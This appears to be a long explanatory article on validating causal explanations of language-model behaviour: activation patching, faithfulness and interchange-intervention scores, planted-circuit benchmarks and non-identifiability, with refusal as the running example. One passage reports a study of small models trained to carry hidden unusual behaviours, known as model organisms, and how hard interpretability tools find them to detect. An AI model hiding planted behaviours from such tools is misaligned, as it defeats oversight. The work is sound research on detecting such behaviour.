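# Validating causal explanations of AI model behaviour without a ground-truth causal graph

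## What is a causal explanation of a model, and what does it lack without a reference graph?

A causal explanation of an AI model is an account of which internal parts, concepts or reasoning steps cause its outputs. Researchers usually express it as a causal graph, which is a set of variables with arrows showing which ones directly affect which others. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that looks for such explanations inside neural networks. It aims to recover the mechanism, meaning the parts and causal steps by which a model produces a behaviour. For example, a chat model will explain how to feed a neighbour's dog but refuse to explain how to poison it, and a causal explanation of refusal would identify what inside the model makes the difference.

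This is hard to find even though anyone with a network's weights can compute every activation (an internal unit's value for a given input), overwrite any of them and run the model again. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) concede in *Causal Abstraction* that, in an obvious sense, we already know all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model. They add that researchers can measure and manipulate its smallest variables with perfect precision, which nobody can do with the weather, a brain or an economy.

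Describing a model's computation as billions of multiplications doesn't help a human reader understand why the model refused. People want a causal graph with a handful of meaningful variables, but nobody has the correct one for a large trained model. A causal graph known to be correct is called a reference graph, or ground truth. Without one, researchers can't check a proposed explanation by comparing it with the correct graph.

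### Circuits, causal abstractions and concept graphs

Researchers use the phrase "causal explanation" for several different objects, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for another.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers credit with producing a behaviour. The components are typically attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately. A refusal circuit might consist of an early head that detects the word "poison", a middle MLP block that responds to it, and a late head that raises the score of "Sorry" as the first word of the reply. A circuit specifies which parts of the network are involved, but not what each part computes.

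A causal abstraction is a simpler algorithm whose variables respond to interventions as the matching parts of the network do. An intervention sets a variable or an activation to a chosen value to see what changes. For refusal, the algorithm could have two yes-or-no variables: Harm, for whether the request concerns hurting someone, and Instructions, for whether it asks how to do something. The algorithm refuses when both are yes, so it answers "Why do people poison dogs?" because that question doesn't ask for instructions. To test this algorithm, a researcher also needs an alignment, which pairs each variable with some part of the network.

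The remaining kind of causal explanation is a graph over concepts or reasoning steps, inferred from what the model writes. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) presents an automated method for classification tasks. The target model extracts concepts that separate the classes it predicts, rates each text on those concepts, and writes altered versions of the texts. A causal discovery step then builds a graph over the concepts and the prediction. For refusal, arrows might run from "mentions poison" and "claims to be a vet" to "user means harm", and from there to "refuses".

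The paper argues that this graph reflects the model's internal reasoning, since the same model supplies the concepts, the ratings and the rewrites. That seems a weak guarantee, because a model's rating of a text is also an output, and the process that produces it may differ from the one that produces the refusal.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort causal questions by the rungs of Judea Pearl's causal ladder, with refusal as the worked example. Evidence from one rung is not enough to support claims on the next.

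The lowest rung is association. A researcher collects prompts, notes whether the model refused each one, and records the activations *h* at some layer. If *h* helps to predict the refusal *y*, so that p(*y* | *h*) differs from p(*y*), then refusal is decodable from that layer. Joshi and colleagues allow no stronger conclusion from this evidence. The layer may play no part in the decision, because an earlier layer could hold another concept, such as the presence of a violent word, that affects both *h* and the refusal.

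On the second rung, the researcher intervenes by replacing *h* with a chosen value *h̃*, letting the rest of the computation run, and comparing p(*y* | do(*h* := *h̃*)) with the ordinary refusal rate. If the rate changes, intervening here affects refusal under the tested conditions. This doesn't establish that *h* is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the edit will still work against a new jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round the refusal. Other pathways may be able to produce the same effect, and a change that is sufficient to produce refusal may differ from what the model needs when it refuses without intervention. The same limits apply to steering, where adding a fixed direction to the activations makes the model refuse more. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, steering yields a control handle, and it is a separate claim that the direction is a variable in the model's own computation.

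Questions on the top rung concern a single case. For example, if a particular jailbreak succeeded, which change to the activations *would have* made the model refuse that prompt? The answer covers only that run. Extending it to other inputs requires a structural model, which is a set of equations for how the variables depend on each other.

Joshi and colleagues seem too pessimistic about single cases when they regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. An engineer can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, whereas a doctor cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) points out that a component's effect can be computed exactly once the input and its corrupted counterpart are fixed. The hard parts are choosing what to hold fixed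 and what to substitute, and then drawing any conclusion about other prompts.

Claims in the literature often sound stronger than their evidence supports. In a pilot annotation of 50 papers and 186 claims, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half of the claims can be read as stronger than the method supports. They judged a claim's strength largely by its verbs, such as "encodes" or "mediates", which researchers may use only by convention. The figure is therefore evidence of loose wording, but little guide to how many of the findings are wrong.

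### Activation patching, circuit faithfulness and interchange interventions

Most evidence on the second rung comes from activation patching: replacing an internal activation with the value it takes on another input, to measure its effect on the output. Let the clean input *x* be the question about poisoning the dog and the corrupted input *x*<sub>corr</sub> the question about feeding it. Let *Y* be the model's raw score (its logit) for "Sorry" as the first word minus its score for "Sure". For a component *e*, such as one attention head, *M*<sub>e</sub>(*x*) is the activation it has on input *x*. The indirect effect of the component, in the form that Méloux and colleagues use, is

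$$S(e, x, x_{\text{corr}}) = Y(x, M_e(x_{\text{corr}})) - Y(x, M_e(x))$$

The first term is *Y* in the patched run, where the model reads the poisoning question but head *e* is set to its value from the feeding question. The second is *Y* in the clean run. In an invented example, *Y* is 4 in the clean run and 1 in the patched run, so the indirect effect is 1 − 4 = −3, which means the head was pushing towards refusal.

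Researchers average such scores over many pairs of prompts, though the scores vary widely between inputs. Calculating them exactly requires separate runs for every component, so researchers use approximations for larger models. The best known is edge attribution patching, which estimates a connection's effect by multiplying the change in its activation by a gradient.

The choice of the second prompt matters a good deal. Patching from "How do I feed a dog?" isolates the components that respond to harm. Patching from "Why do people poison dogs?" keeps the harm but removes the request for instructions, so it may identify a different set of heads. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) accept in *MIB* that the counterfactual input largely defines the task.

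Once a researcher has picked out a circuit, the usual test is circuit faithfulness: how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's output. Mueller and colleagues define it as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where *m* is a difference in logits, *N* the full network, *C* the circuit with everything outside it replaced, and ∅ the network with every component replaced. Suppose *m* is 4 for the full model, −1 with everything replaced, and 3 for the circuit. Then *f* = (3 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.8.

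Other papers count the prompts on which the circuit and the model give different answers, or measure the distance between their output distributions. All these scores describe how the circuit behaves when the rest of the model is set to replacement values, rather than the values it has when the model runs normally.

The corresponding score for a causal abstraction is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of matched interventions after which the algorithm and the network give the same output. For example, if the base input is "Why do people poison dogs?", setting Instructions to the value it has for "How do I feed a dog?" makes the algorithm refuse. The pair counts as a success if the network also refuses when the matching activations from the second question are swapped in.

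Mueller and colleagues illustrate IIA with addition. In 17 + 25, the algorithm carries a one. If that carry is replaced with the carry from 30 + 47, which is zero, the output of both the algorithm and the network should change from 42 to 32.

A network can give the right answer on every input and still fail this test. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) constructs a tiny network that computes "p and q" without error, the same logical form as the refusal rule above. The network adds two hidden units, subtracts 1.8, and outputs true if the result is positive. Suppose the first unit stands for p. On the input (false, true), the second unit is 0.94. If we then set the first unit to 0.60, its value on (true, true), both variables in the algorithm are true, so the algorithm outputs true. But the network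 outputs false, because 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26.

The fault here is in the alignment. The network's weights rotate its two inputs by 20 degrees, so each hidden unit holds a mixture of p and q. Rotating the hidden values back makes every interchange give the right result. That paper introduces distributed alignment search, which finds such rotations by gradient descent.

On two-digit addition, Mueller and colleagues report that distributed alignment search reached at best 65% IIA for the carry variable in Llama-3.1 8B and 35% in Gemma-2 2B. Without a reference graph, it is unclear whether these models do not carry the one, or whether they do and the search looked for the carry variable in the wrong place or the wrong form.

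### Models with planted mechanisms

Reference graphs exist for networks that researchers have built around a known algorithm. *Tracr* (2023) describes a tool that compiles a human-readable program into the weights of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. The tool was meant to give interpretability researchers something they had lacked, which was networks with known mechanisms on which to test their methods. But compiled networks are not much like trained ones. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) notes that most of their weights and activations are zero and that they never store several features in the same units, whereas trained networks are thought to do so.

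InterpBench attempts to close this gap through training. Gupta and colleagues start with a known circuit and assign each of its parts to a component of a new transformer. During training, they apply matching interchange interventions to both and penalise any difference in output. They also intervene on components outside the circuit and penalise any effect, because without this step those components took over some of the computation. The training also includes an ordinary loss on correct answers.

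The result is a set of 86 small transformers. Of these, 85 implement Tracr programs and one implements a simplified circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of finishing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

Knowing the correct circuits helps in comparing discovery methods. Earlier comparisons relied mostly on circuits that humans had found by hand, and two methods, ACDC and subnetwork probing, looked about equally good. On InterpBench, where the correct circuits are known, ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004).

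Even planted circuits may not be an exact ground truth. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with zeros instead of values from other inputs, some components outside the planted circuits affected the output. They acknowledge this possibility, though many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) covers larger models, which have no reference graph. Mueller and colleagues therefore score circuits in GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 by faithfulness across a range of circuit sizes. They can check the edges themselves in only one model, which was specially trained to contain a known IOI circuit. For that model they use AUROC, roughly the chance that a method ranks a true edge above a false one.

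The best method scored 0.81 and random guessing scored 0.44. Exact patching of every edge scored 0.28, below random guessing, although it had the best faithfulness score of any method on IOI in GPT-2. The two results do not contradict each other, because they come from different networks and Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples to save time. Still, it is uncomfortable that the only result checked against a known correct graph disagrees so sharply with faithfulness, the standard score elsewhere.

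Later work has added to these benchmarks without changing the basic position:

- The public competition reported in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) used MIB. Combining several methods, and filtering out components with unstable effects, worked well for finding circuits, with faithfulness again as the yardstick.
- *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds on InterpBench with 84 circuits and 163 annotated components, to test whether AI agents can describe what each component does.
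- For *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), researchers tried to plant 30 further programs. In 21 cases the trained transformer failed to reproduce the program's behaviour, and one program did not compile in time, which left 8.

That last result suggests a selection effect. The benchmarks contain only mechanisms that someone could write as a short program and train into a small network. The mechanism behind Llama's refusals may not be of this kind.

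Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their models are very small and run one algorithm each, while a language model handles many subtasks. They defend the benchmark as a worst-case check, arguing that a method that fails on InterpBench will not give faithful results on a state-of-the-art model. That inference is not quite safe, because they also found that gradients in their trained models were very small. This could explain why some gradient-based methods did badly, and those methods might not fail in the same way on an ordinary network. Success on InterpBench is even weaker evidence of how a method will perform on a language model. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) likewise warns that algorithms identified in Tracr's synthetic transformers may not generalise to naturally trained ones.

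*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere, 2026) gives direct evidence that the way a behaviour is planted in a model affects how easily interpretability tools can find it. The researchers used seven techniques to train 61 small language models to have particular unusual behaviours (such models are called "model organisms"). They knew which behaviour they had planted, but not the circuit behind it. Ease of detection depended strongly on the training objective, the behaviour, the architecture and the way the training data was produced. Differences in how strongly the models showed the behaviour did not fully explain this variation. The behaviour was often harder to find when it was mixed into a more realistic training run than when it was added afterwards, which is the standard method. A tool may therefore do well on standard model organisms because of how they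 are made.

Researchers can also use planted circuits to test the faithfulness measure itself. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took ten InterpBench models and made rival circuits of equal size by swapping components in and out of the planted one. They then ranked the circuits by faithfulness and compared that ranking with how often each circuit gave the same answer as the intact model on new prompts.

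When the replacement values came from other prompts, the worse of the planted circuit and its rival got the higher faithfulness score in at most 9.3% of comparisons on any task, and the loss in agreement was under half a percentage point. When the replacement values were zeros, this happened in 71.7% of comparisons on one task, with an average loss of 61 points. Some rivals outscored the known mechanism while reproducing much less of the behaviour. However, Geng and colleagues also measure agreement under replacement, so their standard of "worse" is not independent of the practice they criticise.

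Synthetic datasets offer a weaker kind of reference, because knowing the correct way to solve a problem does not tell a researcher how a given network solves it. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers on short logical proofs generated from fixed rules, so they knew the full structure of the task but not the circuits inside the models. They then compared an ordinary model with one in which training had forced 75% of the weights to zero. The two appeared to share most of their important attention heads under a fixed top-ten rule, but much of that overlap vanished when ties between equally scored heads were broken at random.

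### What researchers use instead

Researchers therefore use indirect tests for large trained models. They can test for invariance by checking whether a relation, such as the effect of perceived harm on refusal, is the same in every environment, for instance across languages or prompt styles. They can test for stability by checking whether a procedure returns nearly the same explanation when the data, settings or method vary. They can also check a graph for internal consistency. If harmful wording in the graph affects refusal only through the model's estimate of the user's intent, then changing the wording while holding that estimate fixed should not change the refusal rate.

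An explanation should also predict new cases, including jailbreaks and interventions that weren't used to find it. Finally, researchers can compare its score with the score the same method gives on a null model, a randomised network or dataset where there is nothing to find. A refusal circuit with a faithfulness of 0.8 is much less impressive if the same search finds an equally faithful one in a network with random weights.

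## Can the evidence single out one explanation?

Two quite different explanations of refusal can score equally high on faithfulness or IIA. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence and assumptions together rule out all others. If several remain, they form an equivalence class, a set of explanations that we cannot distinguish using the available evidence.

Suppose two attention heads in a chat model always become active together, and the refusal score rises by 4 points when they do. The first head might contribute all 4 points, or the second might, or each might contribute 2. A researcher who only observes the model can estimate only the total. Increasing the number of prompts from 100 to 10,000 might reduce the standard error of that total from 0.4 to about 0.04, but it wouldn't show how the total divides between the heads.

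The uncertainty about the total is sampling noise, which shrinks as data accumulates. The uncertainty about the split is non-identifiability, which remains even with unlimited data of the same kind. In statistics, a model is identifiable if

$$P_{\theta_1} = P_{\theta_2} \;\Rightarrow\; \theta_1 = \theta_2$$

where θ stands for the unknown parameters and *P*<sub>θ</sub> for the distribution of data they produce. In words, different parameters never produce exactly the same data. The two heads violate this condition, because contributions of (4, 0) and (2, 2) look identical from outside.

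The total is still identifiable, since every pair in the class adds up to 4. Joshi and colleagues define "identifiable up to an equivalence class" along these lines: the quantity is the same for every explanation within a class and differs between classes. A researcher who measures it can learn which class is correct, but not which explanation within it.

A different kind of evidence can shrink the class. If patching the first head alone lowers the score by 3 and the heads' contributions add up, those contributions are 3 and 1. This inference is wrong if the second head compensates whenever the first is missing. So an identifiability claim always depends on assumptions as well as data. It also depends on which tests the researcher can run. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a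 magnet.

Whether the evidence singles out one circuit is a separate question from how much circuits vary when researchers resample the data. A procedure could return the same circuit every time and still be choosing arbitrarily among equally good ones.

### Every explanation of a small network

Nobody can list all the candidate explanations of a language model's behaviour, so it is hard to know how large an equivalence class is. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) therefore used networks small enough for them to check every candidate. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each. They trained it on XOR, the logical function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

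One strategy for finding an explanation, "where-then-what", is to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its parts. Most circuit research does this. Another, "what-then-where", is to pick an algorithm and then look for parts of the network that respond to interventions as the algorithm's variables should. Distributed alignment search works this way.

Neither strategy gave a unique answer. Starting from circuits in a network with six hidden units, Méloux and colleagues found 85 that reproduced the behaviour. Each had an average of 535.8 interpretations, giving about 45,500 circuit-interpretation pairs. Starting from algorithms, they found 159 mappings onto the network.

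They describe four kinds of non-uniqueness:

- **Several circuits reproduce the behaviour.** This happens easily if the network has redundant parts. If two units both detect "at least one input is true", a circuit can leave out either of them.
- **One circuit has several interpretations.** The same units and connections are compatible with different assignments of logic gates.
- **Several algorithms fit the network.** XOR can be "at least one, but not both", or it can be "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both are correct, but they have different intermediate variables.
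- **One algorithm fits in several places.** If a later layer carries forward a value from an earlier one, a researcher may be able to locate the same variable in either layer.

One circuit can have hundreds of interpretations, and even a much smaller, invented network has a few. Its inputs, *a* and *b*, are each 0 or 1. The unit *h*<sub>1</sub> adds them, and the unit *h*<sub>2</sub> is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. The output is *h*<sub>1</sub> − 2*h*<sub>2</sub>, and a positive value means true.

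| *a* | *b* | *h*<sub>1</sub> | *h*<sub>2</sub> | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The obvious interpretation is that *h*<sub>1</sub> computes "*a* or *b*", *h*<sub>2</sub> computes "*a* and *b*", and the output unit computes "*h*<sub>1</sub> and not *h*<sub>2</sub>". But the output unit could also compute "*h*<sub>1</sub> XOR *h*<sub>2</sub>". The two gates disagree only when *h*<sub>1</sub> is false and *h*<sub>2</sub> is true, and no input produces that combination.

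An intervention can distinguish them by giving *h*<sub>1</sub> its value from the input (0, 0) and *h*<sub>2</sub> its value from (1, 1). The output is then 0 − 2 = −2, which counts as false. An XOR gate would have returned true, so that interpretation is wrong.

No intervention can rule out a third interpretation, in which a low value of *h*<sub>1</sub> means true. Then *h*<sub>1</sub> computes "neither *a* nor *b*" and the output unit computes "neither *h*<sub>1</sub> nor *h*<sub>2</sub>". This ambiguity seems harmless, because the third interpretation describes the same numbers with the labels swapped. A large number of interpretations is therefore more worrying the more of them differ in more than labelling.

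The counts also depend on the network. Another example network in the same paper has 59 circuits and 114,230 interpretations. Méloux and colleagues varied the network's size, the number of tasks it learns, the noise and the training distribution, and they describe the non-identifiability as systematic.

A unique circuit is probably harder to find in a larger network, because there are more candidates. The XOR network has 6 + 9 + 3 = 18 connections, so there are 2<sup>18</sup>, or 262,144, possible subsets of connections to keep. Adding one unit to each hidden layer gives 28 connections and about 268 million subsets. Extra tasks might make the search easier, because a unit that several tasks rely on is harder to remove or reinterpret.

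These counts should not be extrapolated directly to language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a circuit needs to get just four answers right. A refusal circuit has to work on thousands of prompts, which eliminates many candidates. But language models also have vastly more components, and researchers accept circuits that reproduce the behaviour only approximately, both of which increase the number of candidates. Counting the resulting circuits would not show whether they are interchangeable in function.

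### How an unrestricted alignment map makes the test empty

The number of algorithms that fit a network also depends on which alignments a researcher allows. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that when any alignment is allowed, every algorithm for the task fits perfectly under fairly mild assumptions.

An alignment map φ is an invertible function that converts a layer's activations into a new list of numbers, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. To set a variable to its value from another prompt, a researcher converts the activations from both prompts with φ, replaces the variable's numbers with those from the other prompt, converts back with φ<sup>−1</sup>, and runs the rest of the network. In distributed alignment search φ is a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

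The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts.
- Every layer preserves all information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
- At every layer, for each possible output, some setting of the activations produces it.
- The network is deep and wide enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one spare unit in each layer.
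- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers almost surely satisfy the information assumption before training. They acknowledge that the assumption about outputs can fail in theory, because some architectures cannot produce every word in their vocabulary, but they cite evidence that this is rare in practice. The theorem covers interventions that use values from other inputs, the kind normally used to measure IIA.

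The proof constructs φ in two steps. First, in each coordinate, φ assigns a different real number to every set of activations the network can reach. This is possible because there are only countably many such sets but uncountably many real numbers. Each coordinate alone is then enough to identify the whole input.

Swapping coordinates between two prompts usually creates a combination that never occurs in an ordinary run. Nothing has yet fixed what φ<sup>−1</sup> does with these combinations, so in the second step Sutter and colleagues can map each one to activations that make the network give the output the algorithm requires. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. In effect, this stores the algorithm's answers in φ, as in a lookup table.

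An absurd algorithm for refusal shows why this is a problem. It has two variables, Even and Match. Even is true if the prompt has an even number of letters. Match is true if "this prompt should be refused" has the same truth value as Even. The algorithm refuses when Even and Match are equal. This always gives the correct decision, because if Even is true, Match is true exactly when the model should refuse, and if Even is false, Match is false exactly when the model should refuse.

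If the model satisfies the assumptions, there is a map φ that gives an IIA of 100% even to the implausible algorithm that decides whether to help poison a dog by counting letters. Swapping in Even from a prompt with a different parity changes the algorithm's decision, and φ<sup>−1</sup> supplies activations that change the network's decision too. The algorithm can get this score whether or not the model uses it, so the score is no reason to believe that the model does.

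Training may be unable to find a map even if one exists, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of map. The identity map leaves activations unchanged, so each variable has to correspond to its own group of units. The orthogonal linear map, used in distributed alignment search, allows a variable to be a direction that runs across many units. The most flexible map is a reversible neural network, which can bend and stretch the activation space.

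They first tried these maps on a small network that receives two pairs of items and has to decide whether the items match in both pairs or in neither. The identity map generally did worst. With linear maps, IIA fell sharply in the third layer for two of the three candidate algorithms, as in earlier work. This drop, which could be taken as evidence about where the network stores its intermediate results, disappeared when the map was a reversible network. IIA for those two algorithms was then nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps also exceeded 80% IIA on networks with random weights.

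Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on the indirect object task described earlier. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order in which the two names appear. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. The reversible maps nevertheless aligned the algorithm with models of all sizes, and reached 100% IIA on models with random weights.

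The small models were harder to align after training than before it. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training their activations become too concentrated in a few directions for the map to extract the necessary information.

These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. A model with random weights has no mechanism for picking the right name, so the map must perform at least part of the computation. An engineer who found 100% IIA for a refusal algorithm in this way could have found the same score in a model that never refuses.

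In practice, though, not every algorithm passed the test. A third algorithm for the equality task, which copies the first item to an intermediate variable, stayed at around 50% IIA under all three kinds of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their reversible network, because the information seemed to be present in the activations.

The maps also failed on the indirect object task when the training and test sentences had no names in common. They had worked on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test set would not have exposed the problem.

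### Restricting the maps to linear ones

One response is to forbid flexible maps. A rotation has far less freedom than a reversible neural network, so it can't normally store an answer for every combination of prompts. In the largest Pythia model, linear maps approached perfect IIA only at the end of training, and their score roughly followed the model's accuracy. An eight-layer reversible network scored nearly 100% throughout training, even before the model could do the task. On this evidence, the linear score is much more informative than the reversible network's.

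However, a low rate of false positives on random models isn't quite enough to justify the restriction. The usual justification is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store features in linear subspaces of their activations. If a model stores perceived harm nonlinearly, a linear search will miss it, and a low IIA will be only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the variable.

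Sutter and colleagues cite evidence of such curved storage from work in which language models represent days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. Researchers dispute how much these cases weaken the hypothesis, because some of its proponents allow a feature to have several dimensions as long as it behaves linearly under addition and scaling.

The argument for the linear hypothesis is also circular, because its evidence comes from linear maps. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to support the hypothesis after seeing how linear maps follow the model's learning, but they admit that they cannot justify this formally. The IIA of linear maps was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that even linear maps can learn some of the task.

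Researchers had much the same argument about probes, which are small models trained to read a concept from activations. A complex probe may memorise the answers, while a simple one may miss information stored in a complicated form. Researchers proposed solutions that included testing whether the probe can learn arbitrary labels and penalising probes that take longer to describe. Sutter and colleagues say that probing researchers never settled the matter.

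Even linear methods can support more than one explanation. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which patching the expected direction changed the behaviour, and so did activating a direction at right angles to it. Other researchers have replied that such "illusions" may result from the evaluation method, and that they depend on the definition of causality.

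Restricting the map still seems better than not restricting it. The conclusion then takes the form "if the model stores this variable linearly, this algorithm fits and that one does not." That assumption may be reasonable for some features and false for others, so researchers need to argue for it case by case, as Sutter and colleagues also recommend.

### Settling for prediction and control

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation doesn't have to be unique, as long as it predicts what the model does and lets people manipulate it. For example, an engineer who can reliably make a model refuse dangerous requests may not care which of 85 circuits is the real one.

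Joshi and colleagues discuss a related proposal by Neel Nanda and others that researchers judge their work by success on well-chosen proxy tasks. They accept that methods without any guarantee of identifiability have been useful, for example in inducing refusal and in teaching new concepts to chess grandmasters, but they object that this success may not carry over to new conditions. They cite model edits that revert when someone paraphrases the prompt, steering vectors that become miscalibrated on unfamiliar data, and probes that fail when the distribution shifts.

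Suppose every harmful prompt in a dataset contains a violent word and no harmless prompt does. The explanations "the model refuses when it detects harm" and "the model refuses when it detects a violent word" then predict the same refusals across the dataset, and adding more prompts with the same pattern won't show which is right. They predict different responses to "How do I kill a frozen computer process?", so an engineer who chose one because it fit the dataset could be wrong about this prompt.

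The pragmatic view is therefore fine for tested conditions. Problems arise when an engineer relies on the explanation under other conditions, as most safety uses require. But Joshi and colleagues' objection doesn't show that uniqueness is always necessary. The choice between surviving explanations matters only when they disagree about cases that somebody cares about. If they all predict that the model will refuse a certain jailbreak, for example, it doesn't matter which one is right.

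Researchers can test two rival explanations by finding a prompt or an intervention on which they make different predictions, and trying it, rather than by comparing faithfulness scores. In the XOR example, the two readings of the output gate differed on one combination of values, so a single intervention was enough to decide between them.

### Requiring several criteria

Another option is to validate an explanation by several criteria together, as in the "inner interpretability" framework that Méloux and colleagues point to. For a refusal circuit, these criteria might be faithfulness and the indirect tests listed earlier.

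Additional criteria help if they exclude different wrong explanations. In the experiments of Sutter and colleagues, high IIA did not exclude the reversible maps, but a comparison with random models or a test on new names did. By contrast, measuring faithfulness with three slightly different formulas would probably add little, since a misleading circuit that passes one is likely to pass the others.

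A criterion can also single out an explanation that is wrong. Researchers often prefer the smallest circuit that works. This eliminates most of the candidates in a case such as XOR, but a trained network doesn't necessarily use the smallest sufficient set of parts. It may well have redundant parts, and a rule that always removes redundancy would then describe the mechanism incorrectly. The same problem arises when researchers pick the simplest algorithm. Simplicity is a reasonable way to choose which explanation to test first, but it is weak evidence of how the trained network works.

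No number of criteria can separate explanations that differ only in labelling. This limitation matters little, but it makes "exactly one explanation" too strict a target.

### Claiming only the equivalence class

Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers should claim only what the evidence identifies, and should state which quantity they are trying to measure, which interventions they used, and which explanations they still cannot tell apart. For example, a paper on patching would report that patching a head affects refusal, and leave open which other heads could produce the same effect.

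How small the class has to be depends on the purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that classifying prompts into two groups requires little, because any invertible linear remixing of the features, with or without a shift, leaves the groups just as separable. Steering requires finding the right block of related dimensions, but not separating the dimensions within it. Editing one piece of knowledge is the most demanding, since it requires identifying the individual element. They present these as minimum requirements, but list the weakest class that works in practice as an open research question.

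Their discussion of autoencoders shows what happens when researchers claim more than this. An autoencoder has an encoder *r*, which turns data *x* into a set of features, and a decoder *q*, which turns the features back into data. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖*x* − *q*(*r*(*x*))‖². For any invertible function *a*,

$$q(r(x)) = (q \circ a)\big((a^{-1} \circ r)(x)\big)$$

so an autoencoder with features remixed by *a*<sup>−1</sup> has exactly the same error. One solution might have separate features for speech and music, while another blends them. The error gives no reason to prefer either.

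Interpretability researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders, which add a penalty that keeps most features inactive at any one time. The penalty rules out many remixings, but Joshi and colleagues argue that different sparse solutions can still score similarly.

More varied data can rule out some of the explanations that fit the evidence. Joshi and colleagues describe an autoencoder trained on pairs of texts that differ in some concepts. Under the method's assumptions, it recovers the concepts that vary, but not their order or scale. If sentiment and topic always change together, however, the autoencoder can't separate them. Likewise, if every harmful request in a dataset is also rude, we can't tell whether the model responds to harm or to rudeness. Adding polite requests for help with a poisoning would address this.

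This proposal is hard to apply because researchers rarely know everything that is in the equivalence class. Méloux and colleagues could list 85 circuits because their network was tiny. In a large model, a researcher might find five circuits that work without knowing how many others exist. In practice, a claim about the class is therefore often a claim about only the few members that have been found. Those five circuits are still worth reporting, and a connection that all of them share is a better candidate for the mechanism than one that appears in a single circuit, although a sixth circuit might lack it.

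### Whether papers state their assumptions

Readers can judge an identifiability claim only if they know what it assumes. Lin and Liu list assumptions that common methods need, most of which papers leave unstated. Activation patching has three of them:

- **The circuit is complete.** The selected components account for every causal pathway. If a second set of heads can also make the model refuse, this is false.
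- **Patching doesn't activate a dormant pathway.** Otherwise the effect may come from a route that the model does not normally use.
- **The score measures the right thing.** A refusal score based on "Sorry" would misclassify a reply that begins "Sorry to hear about the dog next door" and then gives a recipe for poison.

Causal abstraction depends on the assumption that the search finds genuine alignments and not statistical artefacts, which unrestricted maps violate. The use of sparse autoencoders depends on the assumption that the learned features are the model's own, but Leask and colleagues found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. This assumption was not stated in the papers that relied on it, so readers had no warning of where the method might fail.

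In the May 2026 version of their paper, Lin and Liu report two audits, which may be why summaries of the paper give different numbers. One person coded 10 papers in detail. Two people then independently coded 30 papers, using only the title, abstract, venue, year and type of method.

None of the 10 papers had a section on identification assumptions, although 6 discussed them in part. None contained what Lin and Liu count as a falsifiability test, and 3 included a partial sensitivity analysis. Five used a validation score, such as faithfulness, to support a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions the claim needed, and another 3 did so with caveats. The 2 papers that clearly separated validation from identification were both mainly about the failures of existing methods.

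The audit of 30 papers also found no dedicated sections, but this result, which Lin and Liu emphasise, is much weaker than it sounds. An abstract would hardly ever show whether a paper has such a section, so the coders would probably have recorded zero even if several papers had one. The two coders also agreed on only 57% of papers when judging how fully assumptions were disclosed. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.26, where 1 is perfect.

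Lin and Liu selected the 10 papers deliberately, and they say that neither audit estimates how common the problem is in the field. The detailed audit does show that well-known papers using several methods have omitted these assumptions, but not that the assumptions were false or that the papers' conclusions were wrong.

Lin and Liu take their remedy from econometrics, where researchers who claim a causal effect are expected to explain why their data identifies it. They want interpretability researchers to state whether a claim is causal, name the identification strategy, list its assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) similarly calls for shared guidelines, developed through continuous collaborative reviewing.

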